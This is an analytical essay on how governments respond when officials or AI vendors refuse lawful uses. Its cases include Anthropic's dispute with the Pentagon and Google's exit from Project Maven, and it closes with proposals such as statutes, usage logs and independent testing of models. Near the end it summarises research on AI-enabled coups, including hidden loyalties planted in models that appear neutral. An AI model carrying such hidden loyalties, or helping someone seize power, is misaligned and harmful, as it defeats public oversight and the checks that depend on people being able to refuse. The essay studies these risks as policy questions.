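The second claim has good support. Ten years after Poland's amendment, ministers could still pick their top officials without a competition. Turkey's parliament extended the power to dismiss suspected staff after the emergency ended. In the United States, about 8,000 officials have lost the right to appeal to an outside body. The exceptions are Biden's quick revocation of Schedule F and the return of Poland's judges.

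The evidence that refusal causes the response is much weaker. Hungary and Poland changed their rules without any recorded refusal. In Trump's first term, the most visible resistance came from his own appointees, but Schedule F targeted career staff. If refusal were the main cause, the people who refused should have been the main targets.

Starting with purges and looking back for resistance also creates a selection problem, because it misses the refusals that led to nothing. A list of purges would look the same whether governments purged after one refusal in fifty or one in two. Estimating the risk would require a list of refusals drawn up without regard to what happened next, and nobody has compiled one.

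Refusals that did not lead to a purge are easy to find. When the Civil Rights Division's lawyers declined to sue Yale, the Justice Department found other lawyers. In South Korea in 2024, several military commanders refused orders during the constitutional crisis over the president's declaration of martial law, and the president later lost his office. The commanders' refusals probably prevented something worse, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*.

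An AI supplier has also refused work without being punished. *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Business Law Today, 2026) recounts that in 2018, Google employees told management that the company "should not be in the business of war". They wanted it to cancel Project Maven, which used AI to find vehicles and other objects in drone footage. Google let the contract lapse. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies, did not blacklist Google, and later gave it new work.

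Google left, whereas Anthropic wanted to keep supplying the Pentagon under its own limits. Leaving probably provokes less anger because the customer stays free to do what the vendor objects to, but that freedom is also its drawback. Resignations by officials have the same drawback. An FBI supervisor in Minneapolis quit in January 2026 after being told to stop investigating an immigration agent who had killed a woman, according to Brookings' *When told to break the law, must feds just follow orders?* She avoided taking part in the decision by resigning, but this did not change it.

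A list of refusals would also omit people too afraid to refuse. In 2025 a court barred the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, from Social Security records. Brookings reports that many employees kept giving the team access because they feared for their jobs. The threat of dismissal weakened the court order without a purge.

Open refusal can also bring in outsiders who would otherwise not have known about the dispute. Within three weeks of Trump's post about Anthropic, the D.C. Circuit's docket listed supporting briefs from retired senior officers, 149 former judges, the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute and a group of Catholic theologians. Forethought credits the dispute with putting autonomous weapons and surveillance on Congress's agenda, though Congress may still place no limits on either.

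Whether Anthropic's refusal backfired depends on what would have happened if it had agreed. Agreeing would have ended its two exclusions immediately, so the public would have lost those limits on the Pentagon's work either way. But the refusal may have made other companies less willing to set limits of their own. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Lin's August ruling in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, cites trade associations whose members fear similar treatment. Anthropic argues that the D.C. Circuit's decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The fear is reasonable, though the associations and Anthropic both have an interest in expressing it.

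### A vendor that declines a lawful use

Suppose a company supplies a language model to a federal police agency. The agency buys phone-location records from data brokers and wants the model to combine them with social media posts to profile people who attend protests. Assume this is lawful. The company declines this one use and offers to support every other use.

The agency could renegotiate, perhaps by agreeing to profile only people it suspects of a crime. The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's exclusions for two years and was still exchanging drafts with the company after designating it a risk, so a government can accept a limited product if it wants to. Renegotiation would preserve the most restraint, but it becomes harder once the argument is public, because any concession then looks like a defeat.

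An agency can respond to a refusal by turning to someone else, as the Justice Department did with its lawyers in the Yale case and the Pentagon did after Google left Maven. If a rival accepts all lawful uses, the agency gets its profiles and the refusal has only delayed it. A rival might set its own limits, as OpenAI said it had. But Tech Policy Press' *Defining Moral Reasoning as Supply Chain Risk Threatens America's AI Advantage* argued that a limit to "lawful" use means little under an administration that often breaks the law.

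The agency's other options depend on how easily it can switch vendors. On February 28, less than a day after Trump's ban, the military used Claude in its attack on Iran, according to the Internet Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026). Claude is hard to remove, according to Goodwin and Salem's *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?* (2026), because Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon all build it into products that federal agencies use. Programmers also write software with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and nobody can reliably identify that software afterward.

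A government lawyer who declines a case affects that case, but an AI vendor's terms can apply in every agency that uses its model. A government therefore has better reason to worry about a vendor's refusal than about most officials'. The vendor's wider reach also gives it more bargaining power and gives the government more reason to use threats.

The third course is exclusion under Section 4713, the procurement statute that the D.C. Circuit considered, which the heads of civilian agencies can use as well as the Pentagon. Bloomberg Government reported that at the hearing in May, Judges Katsas and Rao suggested that a model's unpredictability and the government's distrust of its maker could justify exclusion. Every large language model is somewhat unpredictable, so on that reasoning an agency could exclude almost any vendor it had stopped trusting. CCIA, the trade group, warns that this creates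 uncertainty for contractors. A police agency would still have a weaker case than the Pentagon, because the judges relied heavily on the needs of an army at war.

Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues that refusing a contract term is not speech, but that a company can still win a free speech claim if the government punished it for what it said. A vendor that refuses quietly may therefore provoke less anger but also have less legal protection.

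A careful government could avoid Hegseth's mistakes. Lin distinguished Anthropic's case from an unsuccessful challenge by AFGE, the federal employees' union, to an executive order that had a legitimate basis in national security. The hostile remarks in that case appeared only in accompanying talking points, whereas Trump and Hegseth put theirs in the orders themselves. An agency that excluded the company from only its own systems, in a memo without hostile remarks, would be much harder to beat in court. The Justice Department has also left open whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president; its lawyer declined to give Lin a yes or no answer.

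The fourth course would be to compel the company to supply the model without limits, and no case shows how that would end. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president require companies to accept and prioritize contracts needed for national defense. Hegseth threatened to use it but did not. The nearest parallel is Poland's "muzzle law", which kept judges in their jobs but punished them for questioning colleagues' appointments. If the model itself declined to build the profiles, the agency would need the company to retrain it, and unwilling engineers could do that badly. Dorf on Law also raises a possible free speech defense, since models like Claude are in a sense built out of expression, but takes no view on whether it would work.

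Finally, the government could build its own model. Goodwin and Salem recommend this, especially for national security, because career staff would then design the tools and answer to the public for them. But those staff would likely be moved into Schedule Policy/Career, and engineers who can't appeal their firing would find it hard to insist on limits to what the model does. A government model trained to accept every order could also be as hard to undo as Poland's disciplinary system for judges.

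When a vendor refuses and a competitor is willing, an agency would probably switch, since that is the easiest response. The Pentagon had other suppliers and still tried to punish Anthropic across the economy, which suggests that it also wanted to deter other vendors from refusing. A second vendor that refused would therefore face more risk if officials thought others might follow.

### Who would be left to refuse

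Most writers on AI and state power worry more about AI replacing people who might have refused than about how a government treats one vendor. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI systems could replace those others. The paper names three dangers: a leader could openly deploy systems loyal to him alone, someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that appear neutral, or a small group could keep the most powerful capabilities to itself. It recommends that developers and governments adopt rules against such uses and check models for hidden loyalties.

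*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a slower version. Governments depend on soldiers and police, who can refuse orders and whom leaders can't risk antagonizing too much. Automating their work weakens both checks. A Lawfare essay extends the concern to Congress and the courts, on the hypothesis that AI will strengthen the executive at their expense unless policy prevents it.

These are forecasts, and the South Korean episode is only one example of the check that could be lost. But the risk they describe is larger than the loss of one company's contract terms. If an agency responded to resistance by replacing its staff with a model that accepted all lawful uses, it would also lose the people who could report unlawful ones. Goodwin and Salem point out that a career official's disclosure about military aid to Ukraine led to Trump's first impeachment.

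Defenders of full government control would answer that much resistance is not worth preserving, because someone who backdates hiring papers to evade a freeze does not protect democracy, and a company's executives have no mandate to decide how a country fights. AFPI's Joel Thayer says Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates by reserving control over lawful uses, though he accepts that invoking national security should not end judicial review. As in Anthropic's case, the argument is weaker against a limit fixed in advance than against case-by-case approval.

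The legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe and Ketan Ramakrishnan try to distinguish the refusals worth keeping from the rest. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws, so that an agent would refuse an order to commit a crime. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) says officials should verify that an agent obeys the law before they give it any power in government work.

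Their proposal answers much of Thayer's objection, because legislatures and courts, not a company, would set the limits. But someone must decide what the law requires before a court has ruled, and people get this wrong. A model could make the same error thousands of times in a day. A law-following model would also build the protest profiles, since they are lawful. Anthropic's dispute was largely about such uses, where Amodei thought the law had fallen behind the technology.

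### Narrow refusals, statutes and outside checks

A vendor could refuse only a few uses and disclose them before the government signs a contract. The government could then plan around them, and a commander would not discover a limit during an operation. Anthropic's two exclusions mostly fit this description, but disclosure did not protect the company, and its offer to consider exceptions by telephone probably did harm.

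A vendor's limit on its model is easier to defend if it is fixed, the company has tested how the model behaves near it, and the contract sets out how the customer can move to another supplier. Few governments would publicly demand a model that helps with a coup, so a refusal of that kind should attract little retaliation. A refusal to do something the government is already planning will always be harder to sustain.

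Even when a customer accepts a limit on use, the limit may have little effect if the company cannot see whether the customer respects it. Anthropic could not monitor the Pentagon's use of Claude, and Forethought notes that government contracts often forbid vendors from keeping any data. The Toda Peace Institute's *When the Guardrails Come Off* therefore proposes that independent technical bodies with security clearances verify that contractual safeguards work in classified systems.

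Statutory limits have a clear advantage over contract terms because they bind every supplier. An agency could not escape them by switching suppliers, and no company would face punishment alone. They would also address the complaint that company executives are making decisions that belong to elected officials. Goodwin and Salem suggest that Congress bar contractors from supplying AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, or require the Pentagon to certify that it does not use AI for these purposes. They cite Section 889 of a 2019 defense act, which restricted purchases from certain Chinese companies. Agencies then turned that section into procurement rules.

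Forethought thinks this is feasible because Congress has to pass defense and intelligence bills every year and can attach such limits to them. It also points out that only a Pentagon directive now governs autonomous weapons, and the department could rescind it at any time. Trump revived Schedule F with a signature, which shows the risk of relying on rules that the executive branch can change on its own.

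A statute would offer stronger protection, but it could still fail. The Trump administration has argued that the Constitution overrides laws protecting officials from dismissal, and a president could make a similar argument about laws that limit how the military fights. If the president's party controls Congress, it could also change the statute, much as PiS used its control of Poland's parliament to rewrite the rules for senior posts. And legislators would have to define "mass surveillance" well enough that the agency with the protest profiles could not avoid the law by calling them something else.

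Someone also has to check whether agencies comply. Forethought proposes complete logs of government AI use, kept as federal records, and better protection for whistleblowers who go to Congress. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Conflict of Interest* recommends that Congress set up its own technical team to test whether government models put the law above any official in the executive branch. Placing the team under Congress makes sense after *Trump v. Slaughter*, since an evaluator inside the executive branch might not stay independent for long.
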